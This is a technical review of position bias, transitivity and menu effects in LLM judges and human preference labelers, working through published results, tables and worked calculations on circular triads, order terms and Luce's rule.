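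Most of that gap comes from weaker models. Qwen2.5-7B chose whichever option came first in both orders 45.7% of the time, and whichever came second 3.5% of the time. The corresponding rates were 2.2% and 1.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 2.2% and 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 slightly favored the second option, with rates of 1.0% and 6.1%. Position bias was also about three times as strong for questions about relevance as for questions about naturalness.

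Zhang and colleagues found that three models tended to favour the summary shown second when comparing two summaries of the same text. In the notation used here, the order term was −0.22 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with an uncertainty range that includes zero, −1.14 for GPT-4o-mini and −4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The paper's own figures are half as large because its formula doubles the term. If two summaries were equally good and the judge did not call a tie, the second would win 55%, 76% and 99% of the time. In the raw counts, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary was shown second in both orders on 794 pairs, and whichever was shown first in both orders on one pair.

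### What could reconcile the results

The studies disagree partly because they tested different models. Lukassen and Mikhailov both find that weaker or older judges favour the answer shown first, while stronger ones show almost no preference for either position. But model quality cannot be the whole explanation, because two of Zhang's judges behave quite differently in other studies. Norman and colleagues tested these two judges on MT-Bench, which contains chatbot conversations, and on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct.

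| Judge | Study | Task | Verdicts that changed after a swap | Place favored in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Zhang and colleagues | Summaries | not given | Second (273 pairs to 27) |
| GPT-4o-mini | Mikhailov and colleagues | Chatbot answers, five criteria | 33% | First (22.1% to 6.7%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | Norman and colleagues | MT-Bench | 13% | not given |
| GPT-4o-mini | Norman and colleagues | JudgeBench | 38% | not given |
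| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Zhang and colleagues | Summaries | not given | Second (794 pairs to 1) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Norman and colleagues | MT-Bench | 12% | not given |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Norman and colleagues | JudgeBench | 16% | not given |

The closeness of the answers probably explains some of this. When a judge cannot tell which of two JudgeBench answers is correct, its score gap is near zero, so the order determines the verdict. GPT-4o-mini flips three times as often on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which identify the correct answer far more often, flip less on JudgeBench (about 2%) than on MT-Bench (about 4%).

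Differences in how close the answers are can't explain why GPT-4o-mini's pull changes direction, because closeness affects only the size of a pull. Nor can they explain Claude Haiku 4.5's flip rate of 12% on MT-Bench. An order term of −4.7 would usually reverse the verdict on any pair with a score gap well below 4.7, so a flip rate that low would require very large gaps in nearly nine in ten pairs. More likely, the order term itself changes with the task or the prompt, so a tester should estimate it on the task at hand rather than take it from a published table.

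The format of the verdict is another possible explanation. Zhang and colleagues asked for a single letter, while Lukassen and colleagues asked for an explanation before the verdict, which makes a model compare the texts before it chooses a position. Typed decision models write no explanation, and they show the bias. Clef, which Cloudflare built on Qwen3.8-27B, has an excess of 14 points, compared with 6 for Qwen3.8-27B. Lukassen and colleagues caution that the fine-tuning and the form of the request also differ, so their design cannot isolate the cause. In Mikhailov's order test, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3 gave verdicts without a rationale and still showed almost no bias, which is evidence against this explanation.

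None of these studies ran a direct experiment, which would give one model the same summary pairs in both formats and both orders, with repeats in the same order.

### Results for people

There is less evidence on people, and it is older. HelpSteer2-Preference, a set of human preference labels that Nvidia released in 2024, has a 5.1-point imbalance in wins between the two positions. But annotators with no position bias would produce the same imbalance if the stronger answers happened to appear more often in one position.

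Mikhailov's annotators show a larger imbalance. Excluding ties, they preferred answer A to answer B in 58% to 64% of judgments on every criterion except safety. One annotator labeled each pair, so these figures have the same confound. The judge models saw every pair in both orders, so their preference for the first answer is easier to interpret.

CoBBLEr, a 2023 study of cognitive biases in evaluators, found an order effect in crowdworkers too, though a smaller one than in the open language model it compared them with. That model is long out of date, so the comparison is now mostly of historical interest.

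A better test for human annotators randomly assigns each answer's position, so no one has to judge the same pair twice. Neither position gets better answers on average, so any lasting imbalance in wins is position bias. Detecting a gap as small as 5.1 points between the two positions' win rates would take about 3,000 forced choices, for the usual 80% chance of detection. This design measures the group's average bias. To learn which individual annotators depend on order, the tester still has to show them the same pairs again in reverse order.

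### Repeatable judges that follow the order

Repeating a question in the same order cannot detect position bias. In the extreme case, a judge that always picks the answer on the left gives the same verdict every time.

Norman and colleagues found judges that gave nearly the same verdicts on repeated runs but changed some of those verdicts when the answers swapped places. They ran 21 models at temperature zero and measured repeatability for 17 of them with a coefficient that equals 1 when repeated runs agree perfectly. Qwen 3 8B had the highest coefficient on MT-Bench, 0.992, but swapping the answers changed 19% of its verdicts on that benchmark and 37% on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 on MT-Bench, and swapping changed 12% of its verdicts there and 22% on JudgeBench.

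The study also gives Qwen 3 8B a position-bias score of 0.192, defined as the distance between answer A's winning rate and 50%. This score is hard to interpret because, if a judge always picks a winner, the distance cannot exceed half the flip rate, or about 0.095 here. Ties or a difference in the calculation must explain the excess, so the flip rates are safer evidence.

Qwen 3 8B is more biased by order than Minimax M2.7, although its verdicts are more repeatable. Minimax flipped on 18% of MT-Bench pairs, almost as many as Qwen. But Minimax's repeated runs disagree about 11% of the time, judging by how often a run departs from the majority verdict, while Qwen's disagree about 1% of the time. If the flip rates compare single runs, subtracting this noise leaves roughly 7 points of Minimax's flips due to order and 18 points of Qwen's.

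The same thing happens with typed decision models. The model Kev 4B gave the same verdict every time Lukassen and colleagues resubmitted one of the 439 original pairs, but it changed 19% of its verdicts when they swapped the order of the answers.

### Averaging the two orders

If a judge returns probabilities, the tester can average them over the two orders. In the example, X gets (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.70. Each answer appears once in each position, so neither benefits from its position. Lukassen and colleagues tried this with the eight typed decision models. It doubled the number of model calls and changed accuracy against the datasets' own labels by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. Only the largest gain was clearly distinguishable from zero. It came from Tev1, the model with the strongest position bias.

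Averaging over both orders keeps the right winner but distorts the size of the lead. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that order-averaged probabilities generally do not fit a Bradley–Terry model, even if the judge's underlying scores do. Suppose A leads B by 2 points and B leads C by 2, so A leads C by 4, and the order term is 2. The averaged probabilities are 74% for each of the closer pairs and 94% for A against C. Converting these back to logits gives leads of 1.05, 1.05 and 2.74. The two smaller leads no longer add up to the larger one, which matters to anyone who trains a reward model on the averages.

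### Turning flips into ties

Many testers have only a verdict from each order, not a probability. They often declare a winner only if the same answer wins both times, and record a tie otherwise. In the example, X wins 48% of the time, Y wins 8%, and 44% are ties. When the result isn't a tie, X wins 86% of the time, compared with 70% for a single comparison in random order.

This apparent large improvement comes entirely from setting cases aside. If a tie earns half a point, X's expected score is 48% + 22% = 70%, the same as before. The rule leaves the expected score unchanged for any p and q. It makes the remaining labels cleaner but gives no more information about the flipped pairs.

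Counting flips as ties also makes ties hard to interpret. A flip may mean that the answers are equally good, that the judge is noisy or that the order overrode a real preference. Most of the 44% in this example is noise around a clear preference for X. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on summaries, the rule would treat hundreds of position-driven verdicts as judgments that two summaries are equal. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot reveal how often a labeler considers two answers equal. The tester should record flips separately from the ties that a judge declares.

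### Modeling the order term

DIAL estimates each judge's order term b together with the items' scores, then ranks the items by score alone. It uses the two logit equations above and doesn't require every pair to be shown in both orders. Three items are enough if the tester shows A before B, B before C, and A before C. Each logit contains b once, so adding the first two and subtracting the third cancels the scores and leaves b.

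Some designs cannot separate a first-place pull from differences in the items' scores, however much data they produce. If a developer always shows its new models' answers first and older models' answers second, adding 2b to every new model's score has the same effect as a first-place pull of 2b. Cai and colleagues give a general test for spotting such designs. The simplest way for a design to pass is to show at least some pairs in both orders, provided that comparisons link all the items.

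Showing each pair in only one order can make circular preferences look like position bias, because the model assumes that each answer has a score. Suppose a judge has no position bias but prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the tester shows A before B, B before C, and C before A, the judge picks the first answer every time, which the model would count as a pull towards first place. Anyone who also wants to test transitivity should show every pair in both orders.

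In Zhang's summary data, adding an order term to the model raised the average probability it assigned to new sets of human and judge labels by about 14%. Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges in both orders, and report that their method stays accurate when the data contain one order more often than the other. A single order term per judge is still a simplification. GPT-4o-mini's order effect changed direction between tasks, which suggests fitting a separate term for each task and prompt.

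### When swapping improves agreement with people

Averaging a judge's verdicts over both orders brings it closer to people only where order had been overriding a preference the judge shares with them. Suppose people prefer X, and the judge's score gap favors X by 0.3 with an order term of 1. The judge then picks X 79% of the time when X comes first but only 33% of the time when it comes second. The average is 56%, so X wins. If the score gap is zero, there is no preference to recover. If the gap favors Y, averaging makes the judge disagree with people more reliably.

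Human labels can also contain a position bias. If annotators saw each pair in only one order and tended to favor the option shown first, a judge with the same bias would agree with them more often because of it. Swapping the order to correct the judge's bias would then lower its measured agreement with the annotators, even though it made the judge better.

Zhang's results show how much disagreement can remain after the correction. Their model predicted individual human raters' labels from other people's labels, both with and without order-corrected verdicts from GPT-4o-mini. Adding the judge's verdicts raised accuracy from 43.7% to 65.3% for experts but lowered it from 68.9% to 42.3% for crowdworkers. The verdicts pulled the estimated consensus towards the experts' idea of a good summary, which the crowdworkers did not share.

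## Testing transitivity

A judge who gives the same verdict on every pair when the answers are swapped may still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. To find such cycles, the tester collects several answers to one prompt and has the labeler compare every pair.

### Counting circular triads

In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published a way to count circular triads from the number of comparisons each answer wins. In a transitive triple, one answer beats the other two. In a circular triad, none does. An answer with s wins comes top in s(s − 1)/2 triples, one for each pair of answers it beats. Subtracting these transitive triples from the total for n answers leaves

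circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of s(s − 1)/2 over all answers

Suppose five answers are compared in pairs and win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons. Five answers form 10 triples. The answer with four wins beats both others in six of them, the two answers with two wins each do so in one, and the remaining answers in none. A triple is transitive when one answer beats both others, so eight triples are transitive and two are circular.

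Kendall and Babington Smith turned the count into a *coefficient of consistency*:

coefficient = 1 − (circular triads / largest possible number of circular triads)

The largest possible number of circular triads among n answers is n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even. For five answers it is 5, so the coefficient in the example is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. A labeler with no circular triads scores 1, and one with the maximum scores 0.

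A score of 0.6 on five answers is weak evidence of consistency, because a labeler who flips coins scores at least that high 47% of the time. Coin flips make a quarter of all triads circular on average, which is 2.5 of the 10 here, so their average score is 0.5. Of the 1,024 possible patterns of verdicts, 480 contain two circular triads or fewer and so score 0.6 or higher. A coin-flipper gets a perfect 1 about 12% of the time with five answers and 2% of the time with six. A tester who has only five answers per prompt should add up the circular triads over many prompts and compare the total with a quarter of all triads.

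The coefficient expected from coin flips also falls as the number of answers grows, from 0.5 for five answers to 0.25 for ten and 0.09 for thirty. A coefficient of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance with five answers but far better with thirty. The share of circular triples is easier to compare across studies, because coin flips give 25% on average for any number of answers.

When there are too many pairs to compare them all, the tester can choose pairs at random and count circular triads only among triples whose three pairs were all compared. *Can LLMs Rank?* shows that this gives an unbiased estimate. Comparing 40% of the pairs completes about 6% of the triples.

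The order in which answers appear can change the result completely. Consider a judge that always picks the answer shown first:

- If the tester always shows the lower-numbered answer first, answer 1 beats every other answer, answer 2 beats all but answer 1, and so on. The coefficient is 1.
- If the tester randomizes the order for each pair, the verdicts amount to coin flips, and a quarter of the triples are circular.
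- If the tester shows both orders and records a tie when the verdicts disagree, every pair is a tie, and there are no violations.

This useless judge looks perfectly transitive in two of the three designs, so a transitivity score means little without a flip rate beside it.

### Cycles and ties

Kendall and Babington Smith's formula applies only when every pair has a winner. If the judge may declare ties, violations can be strict cycles or can depend on a tie, as when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. Violations that depend on a tie can be reasonable, so they are weaker evidence of incoherence.

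*TrustJudge* attributes most violations to ties. Its baseline method compares each pair in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts differ, so order effects enter the transitivity count as ties. The paper's category of "circular" violations also includes cases where A beats B and B beats C but A only ties with C, so strict cycles must be rarer than that category suggests.

The proposed remedy adds the judge's probabilities from both orders of the answers. Suppose the judge gives X a 75% chance of winning when X comes first, with 5% for a tie and 20% for Y. When X comes second, the figures are 40%, 10% and 50%. The baseline records a tie because the most likely verdict changed from X to Y. Under the remedy, the totals are 115 for X, 15 for a tie and 70 for Y, so X wins. The table shows the share of answer sets with at least one violation under each method.

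| Judge | Sets of four, baseline | Sets of four, added probabilities | Sets of five, baseline | Sets of five, added probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.4% | 8.1% | 54.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3% | 3.8% | 37.0% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 2.8% | 24.3% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.2% | 1.9% | 15.2% | 4.4% |

These rates look high partly because they count sets rather than triples, and a set of five contains ten triples. If violations occurred independently across triples, Llama-3.1-70B's 15.2% violation rate for sets would correspond to only 1.6% for triples. Part of the improvement is also automatic, because a method that produces fewer ties leaves fewer ways to violate transitivity.

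Reasoning training did not help in this test. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 violated transitivity in 44.6% of sets of four under the baseline method, more than twice the rate of the ordinary version.

### Measuring near misses

A count of cycles gives a slight violation of transitivity the same weight as a severe one. Suppose a judge picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. The triple counts as circular whether the judge picks A over C 49% of the time or 1% of the time, but it counts as transitive at 51%.

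*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a softer measure. It uses the Bradley–Terry model to predict each of the three win probabilities from the other two. In this example, the prediction for A over C is 88%. It then calculates how far each observed probability is from its prediction, using a standard distance between probability distributions, and averages the three results.

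The soft measure distinguishes 49% from 1%, but it tests more than transitivity. A judge that picks A over C 80% of the time has a clear ranking and satisfies even strong stochastic transitivity, yet it misses the predicted 88%. A judge that chooses at random matches the measure's prediction for it exactly. The measure is therefore a better test of whether a Bradley–Terry reward model can fit the labels than of whether the judge has a ranking.

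### From GPT-3.5 to newer judges

Xu and colleagues tested two OpenAI models from 2023, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, as judges on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks chatbots by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one fixed baseline chatbot. They showed the judges each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the resulting preferences. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among three chatbots' answers to the same prompt were non-transitive in 4.0% to 8.5% of cases, most often when the chatbots were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23% regardless of how much the chatbots differed in quality, close to the 25% expected from coin flips. Position bias affected at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three comparisons on more than 96% of prompts.

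Position bias could not explain all of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles, because some occurred on prompts where all three preferences stayed the same when the order of the responses was swapped. Asking the judge to reason before answering reduced its position bias but produced more non-transitive preferences.

Xu and colleagues then ranked 20 chatbots 20 times, using each one in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the chatbots kept the same place in every ranking. Between any two rankings, 61% kept their place on average. The researchers attribute the changes to non-transitivity, but found no strict cycle in the overall win rates. In their milder example, GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

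A gap like this can arise even if the judge ranks the three answers consistently on every prompt, because chatbots have different strengths and the win rates combine results from many prompts. The shifting rankings are good evidence against relying on one baseline, but they do not show how much of the problem is due to the judge. When the researchers compared every pair of chatbots and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, the rank correlation with human votes on the website Chatbot Arena rose from 95.0% to 96.4%.

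Those judges are now several generations old. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, tested four newer judges on eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the judges compared the summaries for coherence, 0.8% of triples were circular for Llama-3.1-70B, 1.4% for GPT-4o-mini, 2.2% for Qwen-2.5-72B and 4.1% for Mistral Small 3.1.

Gupta and Kumar warn that these averages obscure how many documents had at least one circular triad, which was between a third and a half. That share is less alarming than it sounds, because each document's eight summaries form 56 triples, any of which could be circular. Llama-3.1-70B averaged about 0.45 circular triads per document. If these were scattered at random, about 36% of documents would have at least one. The actual figure was 33%.

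The warning does apply to Mistral Small. It averaged 2.3 circular triads per document. If these were scattered at random, they would appear in about 90% of documents, but only half had any. The worst document had 17 circular triads (30.4% of its triples), out of a maximum of 20. Its coefficient of consistency was 0.15, below the average of 0.30 for coin flips. Position bias may have contributed, because the judges compared each pair three times and so could not see both orders equally often.

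### SAGE and what its two scores measure

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* introduced SAGE, a test suite of 650 questions with six answers each, in December 2025. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy set, while Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six in the hard set, so those are closer in quality. Each judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders and may declare a tie.

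SAGE reports two scores, and lower is better for both. *Pair instability* is the share of pairs that get different verdicts in the two orders. It is a flip rate that also counts a change from a win to a tie. *Total-order violation* is the smallest number of verdicts, out of 30, that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking with ties allowed.

The researchers tested 13 judges. Gemini-2.5-Pro had the best scores on both sets. Claude 3 Haiku had the worst on the easy set, and Llama-3.1-8B had the worst on the hard set. Both scores were roughly three times as high on the hard set as on the easy one. The table shows five of the judges, with an added column that multiplies pair instability by 15.

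| Judge | Set | Pair instability | 15 × pair instability | Total-order violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Easy | 0.072 | 1.080 | 1.091 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Hard | 0.250 | 3.750 | 4.079 |
| Qwen3-4B | Easy | 0.126 | 1.890 | 1.919 |
| Qwen3-4B | Hard | 0.388 | 5.820 | 6.078 |
| GPT-5-Chat | Easy | 0.143 | 2.145 | 2.158 |
| GPT-5-Chat | Hard | 0.436 | 6.540 | 6.700 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Easy | 0.160 | 2.400 | 2.485 |
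| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Hard | 0.460 | 6.900 | 7.756 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Easy | 0.221 | 3.315 | 3.410 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hard | 0.573 | 8.595 | 8.869 |

The last two columns are almost the same. SAGE's researchers present the scores as separate tests of local and global consistency, but a calculation of our own from their formulas shows that one largely restates the other. A consistent ranking must give opposite verdicts for "X then Y" and "Y then X". If a judge's two verdicts on a pair are not opposites, at least one of them has to change. Every unstable pair therefore adds at least 1 to the total-order violation, and with 15 pairs per question,

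total-order violation ≥ 15 × pair instability

Only the excess over this minimum can reflect inconsistency between pairs, such as a cycle. For the 13 judges, the excess makes up at most 6% of the total-order violation on the easy set and between 2% and 11% on the hard set. The excess on each question is a whole number, so the share of questions with any excess can't be larger than the average excess per question. For Gemini-2.5-Pro on the easy set, at most 2% of questions have any excess.

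A small excess does not prove that a judge has no cycles. If a judge picks the first answer in both orders, the ranking requires one change whichever answer it places higher. A cycle that includes this pair may therefore add nothing to the score. A cleaner test would count circular triads only among triples whose three verdicts all stay the same when the answers are swapped, and report how many triples that leaves. On the hard set, Gemini-2.5-Pro gave stable verdicts on 75% of pairs, which would leave about 42% of triples if instability were independent across pairs.

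The same arithmetic bears on the paper's explanation for inconsistency, *situational preference*, in which the judge applies different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. To test this, the researchers had a judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair. Pair instability fell by 16.1% and total-order violation by 11.0%. Because the excess was so small for every judge, the smaller fall in total-order violation means that the excess grew. The rubric may have made verdicts more stable and so exposed cycles that flips had hidden. Whether or not it did, the measured gain came from fewer order flips, so it is only weak evidence that shifting criteria had been causing cycles.

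SAGE also tested combinations of judges. A panel of three weaker models scored 13% to 15% better than its best member on the easy set. Debates between copies of one model usually made the scores worse.

### Coherent verdicts and stable rankings

A judge can be coherent in every run and still rank the answers differently each time. *Can LLMs Rank?* gives the extreme case of a judge that draws a ranking at random before each run and follows it perfectly. Its coefficient of consistency is always 1, but its rankings are unrelated from run to run. A judge can also be incoherent but stable, since repeating the same circular verdicts in every run always leads to the same final ranking.

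Three small open-weight models decided which of two people or households had the greater need, using three sets of records from homelessness services and one from emergency departments. The researchers measured the stability of the models' rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Llama 3 8B had the highest coefficient of consistency on all four datasets, but its rankings were the least stable on two of them. Qwen2.5 7B had the most stable rankings on all four datasets and the lowest coefficient of consistency on three.

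Each run used a new random sample of 40% of the pairs, so τ reflects the choice of pairs as well as the judge's own randomness. The paper therefore advises collecting more comparisons if the coefficient is high but the rankings are unstable, and says that more data will not help if the coefficient is low. That is true if the judge's preferences are really cyclic, but if careless slips cause the circular triads, repeating each comparison and taking the majority verdict will remove many of them.

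*Can LLMs Rank?* also argues that the judges' errors do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, if a set grows by adding items at equal distances along the scale, most pairs end up far apart and the share of circular triples shrinks towards zero. In the real data, the share stayed about the same as the set grew. But the researchers made the smaller sets by sampling items at random from the large one. A random triple from a random sample is a random triple from the whole set, so the expected share would stay the same for any judge, including one that followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

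### One noisy ranking or several

Psychologists have argued for decades over what a cycle in repeated choices means. The gambles in Tversky's 1969 experiment ranged from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Expected winnings rose with the odds, from $1.46 to $1.83, so someone maximizing them would always take the better odds. Tversky expected people to ignore small differences in the odds, which would create a cycle. He selected eight students who had shown signs of this in a pretest, and several of them produced the predicted cycle in their majority choices. He concluded that people can have intransitive preferences.

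In 2011 Regenwetter and colleagues challenged that conclusion after reviewing Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies. A person who switches between transitive rankings can produce a majority cycle, as Condorcet's example shows, so the researchers tested the triangle inequalities instead. They found that much of the supposed evidence for intransitivity was consistent with a mixture of transitive rankings. Song and colleagues note that this mixture model is more restrictive than weak stochastic transitivity. For five options, only 5% of all possible choice probabilities satisfy the mixture model, while 12% satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

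The challenge weakens the case for human intransitivity but doesn't prove that people are transitive, because 20 choices per pair are too few to detect a slight cycle. The gambles also differ in only two numbers, whereas chatbot answers differ in many ways. SAGE's test of human annotators used chatbot answers but showed the two orders of each pair to different people, so it cannot show whether any individual annotator was transitive.

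In 2025, Song and colleagues gave Tversky's gambles and two similar sets to ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, writing the odds and prizes in six ways. Of 600 statistical tests, 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity, and ten of those were tests of the mixture model. Seven of the 11 came from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and none came from a base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions.

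The base models may have passed because they had no preferences to test. The researchers showed each pair of gambles ten times in each order and pooled the choices. A base model that always picked whichever gamble came first would choose each one 10 times out of 20, which easily satisfies the mixture model.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, published in September 2026, tested whether a single ranking plus noise could explain a model's choices. Seven open-weight models compared every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks. They chose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the city with more people and the isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers varied the wording and the order, and repeated each question.

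Their null model gives every item a score and adds independent noise of the same kind to each. Any such model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so the researchers measured how far each P(AC) fell below the larger of P(AB) and P(BC). In nearly every combination of model and task, the average shortfall was larger than the null model could explain. When they analyzed each wording and order separately, this was true of every combination. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, made intransitive choices about whom to sacrifice. It chose a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

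The researchers propose that each AI model switches between several rankings. In most cases, a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, plus some random choices, predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model. The mixture did best on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. Some of the rankings reflected confusion about facts. One DeepSeek model placed Denver, the 19th-largest American city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one.

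This explanation does not cover every failure. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture used only one ranking, even though the choices had failed the single-ranking test. Uneven noise might explain these cases, because a model with a single ranking can fail strong stochastic transitivity if it is less certain about some items than others. Failing the test therefore rules out only a single ranking with uniform noise.

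*Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026) tested the mixture idea directly. A model judged which of two moral violations was worse in 12 sets of choices, which covered six levels of severity in two orders.

| Model | Sets that satisfy weak stochastic transitivity | Sets with one ranking followed at least 90% of the time on every pair | Sets that fit a mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
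| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| All five models | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

Coin flips over seven options almost never produce a transitive pattern, so 36 out of 60 is strong evidence that the choices have some structure. But no mixture of rankings fits the other 47 sets in the last column. This also rules out the noisy mixtures in *Multiple latent orderings* for those sets, since a Bradley–Terry model can be written as a mixture of rankings.

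Some of those 47 failures may be trivial, because a judge with a single ranking can break the triangle inequality through rare mistakes. For example, the judge might pick A over B and B over C 99% of the time, but A over C only 97% of the time. The count alone does not distinguish these cases from real cycles.

The researchers analyzed the two orders separately, and in 26 of 30 cases swapping the order changed either the ranking or the pattern of violations. In one case it almost reversed Grok's ranking of the seven principles. A strong bias towards one position could cause such a reversal even if the choices within each order were perfectly transitive.

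## Testing whether an added option changes the choice

Transitivity tests show a labeler two answers at a time, but some developers show a longer list and ask for the best answer. If they combine labels from lists of different lengths, they assume that the preference between any two answers does not depend on the rest of the list. Testing that assumption requires at least two lists, one with only answers A and B and one that adds a third answer, C.

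### Measuring the shift

The tester shows the labeler {A, B} many times and calculates the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's share to B's. The tester then does the same with {A, B, C}, leaving out the trials in which the labeler chose C. To balance positions, the tester shows the pair in both orders and the trio in all six. Luce's rule predicts the same log-odds for both menus, apart from noise, which the tester measures by running each menu a second time.

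| Menu | Run | A | B | C | Log-odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | First | 60% | 40% | | 0.405 |
| {A, B} | Repeat | 62% | 38% | | 0.490 |
| {A, B, C} | First | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.693 |
| {A, B, C} | Repeat | 48% | 27% | 25% | 0.575 |

Adding C moved the log-odds by 0.29, while repeating each menu moved them by 0.08 and 0.12. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) removes the noise by squaring the shift and subtracting half the sum of the two squared repeat differences. The squared shift contains noise from one run of each menu, but each squared repeat difference contains noise from two runs of the same menu, so only half of it should be subtracted. Here the result is about 0.07, and its square root, 0.27, estimates the true shift.

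The estimate for a single question is unreliable and can even be negative before the square root is taken, so the tester should average the squared estimates over many questions and then take the root. If the true shares match those in the first runs, detecting the shift on one question with 80% power takes about 960 trials per menu. That is too many for one annotator, so tests on people have to pool questions or annotators.

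Balancing answer positions does not prevent every false alarm. Suppose a judge picks a position at random in 20% of trials, and in the rest picks A over B 80% of the time and never picks C. A beats B by 74% to 26% when only those two are offered, and by 71% to 23% when C is added. The log-odds of A over B rise by 0.09 although the judge's preferences stay the same, because a third of the random picks now go to C. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids this problem by comparing two menus of three answers. The third answers are about equally strong, but only one of them resembles an answer already on the menu.

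### Near-copies, decoys and extremes

Suppose A is a short explanation of inflation and B is a long, complete one, and a labeler chooses each half the time. Under Luce's rule, the labeler will still choose A and B equally often after the tester adds a third explanation, C, whatever C is. Psychologists and marketing researchers predict other results, depending on how C relates to A and B.

| Added option | Example | Predicted effect |
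|---|---|---|
| Near-copy (clone) | A paraphrase of B | C takes its share from B, so A pulls ahead of B |
| Dominated decoy | An answer slightly longer than B and less complete, but more complete than A | B pulls ahead of A (the attraction effect) |
| Extreme option | An answer much longer and more complete than B | B becomes the middle choice and pulls ahead of A (the compromise effect) |
| Unrelated option | A recipe for soup | No change |

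The prediction for clones comes from Tversky's 1972 theory of *elimination by aspects*, in which people pick a feature, discard the options that lack it, and repeat until one option is left. A paraphrase has the same features as its original, so the two are kept or discarded together and split the share of choices the original used to get. If B is paraphrased and the split is even, the log-odds of A over B rise by ln 2, or about 0.69.

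Decoys and extreme options need separate tests, because a labeler can respond to one and not the other. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) describes a chooser who ranks the options on each attribute and favors those with the best average rank. Suppose brevity and completeness count equally, and first, second and third place earn 3, 2 and 1 points. When the decoy is added, B gets 5 points, for coming first on completeness and second on brevity, while A gets 4, for coming third on completeness and first on brevity. When the extreme option is added instead, B comes second on both attributes and all three answers get 4 points, so this chooser shows the attraction effect but not the compromise effect.

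### Changed odds and reversed choices

The table shows four possible results of adding C when the labeler picks A over B 60% of the time without it.

| Shares of A, B and C | Ratio of A to B unchanged | A still ahead of B | No original share has grown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, 30%, 25% | yes | yes | yes |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | no | yes | yes |
| 30%, 38%, 32% | no | no | yes |
| 65%, 30%, 5% | no | yes | no |

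The second result breaks only Luce's rule. The third reverses the preference, so it also breaks the deterministic axiom if A's 60% lead reflects a settled preference. The last result breaks a condition called *regularity*, under which adding an option can't raise the share of any existing one.

Regularity matters because every mixture of fixed rankings satisfies it. A ranking that puts A first among three answers also puts A first in any pair that includes it, so adding an answer can't increase A's share of first places. A group of annotators with fixed rankings could therefore produce any of the first three results, including the reversal, but not the fourth. If an answer's share grows by more than noise would explain, that is evidence that the added answer changed how the labeler evaluated the others.

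### Reasonable violations

*RLHF and IIA* gives a version of the red bus/blue bus problem in which people choose among three guesses at their favorite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half of the people prefer dogs, and the other half prefer cats and don't care whether the guess says "cat" or "feline". When the options are "dog" and "cat", half choose each. When "feline" is added, half still choose "dog", and a quarter choose each of the other two. The ratio of "dog" to "cat" choices doubles, although no one's preference between dogs and cats has changed. The paper shows that assuming Luce's rule can make a reward model score the worse answers higher when annotators choose from four answers at a time.

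The economist Amartya Sen argued that even a reversal can be reasonable, because people can learn something from the menu itself. In his example, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea rather than going home, but goes home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The extra option changes what the guest knows about the host. Labelers can also learn from a menu, so a test for incoherence should add options that give them no new information, such as B with a paragraph deleted.

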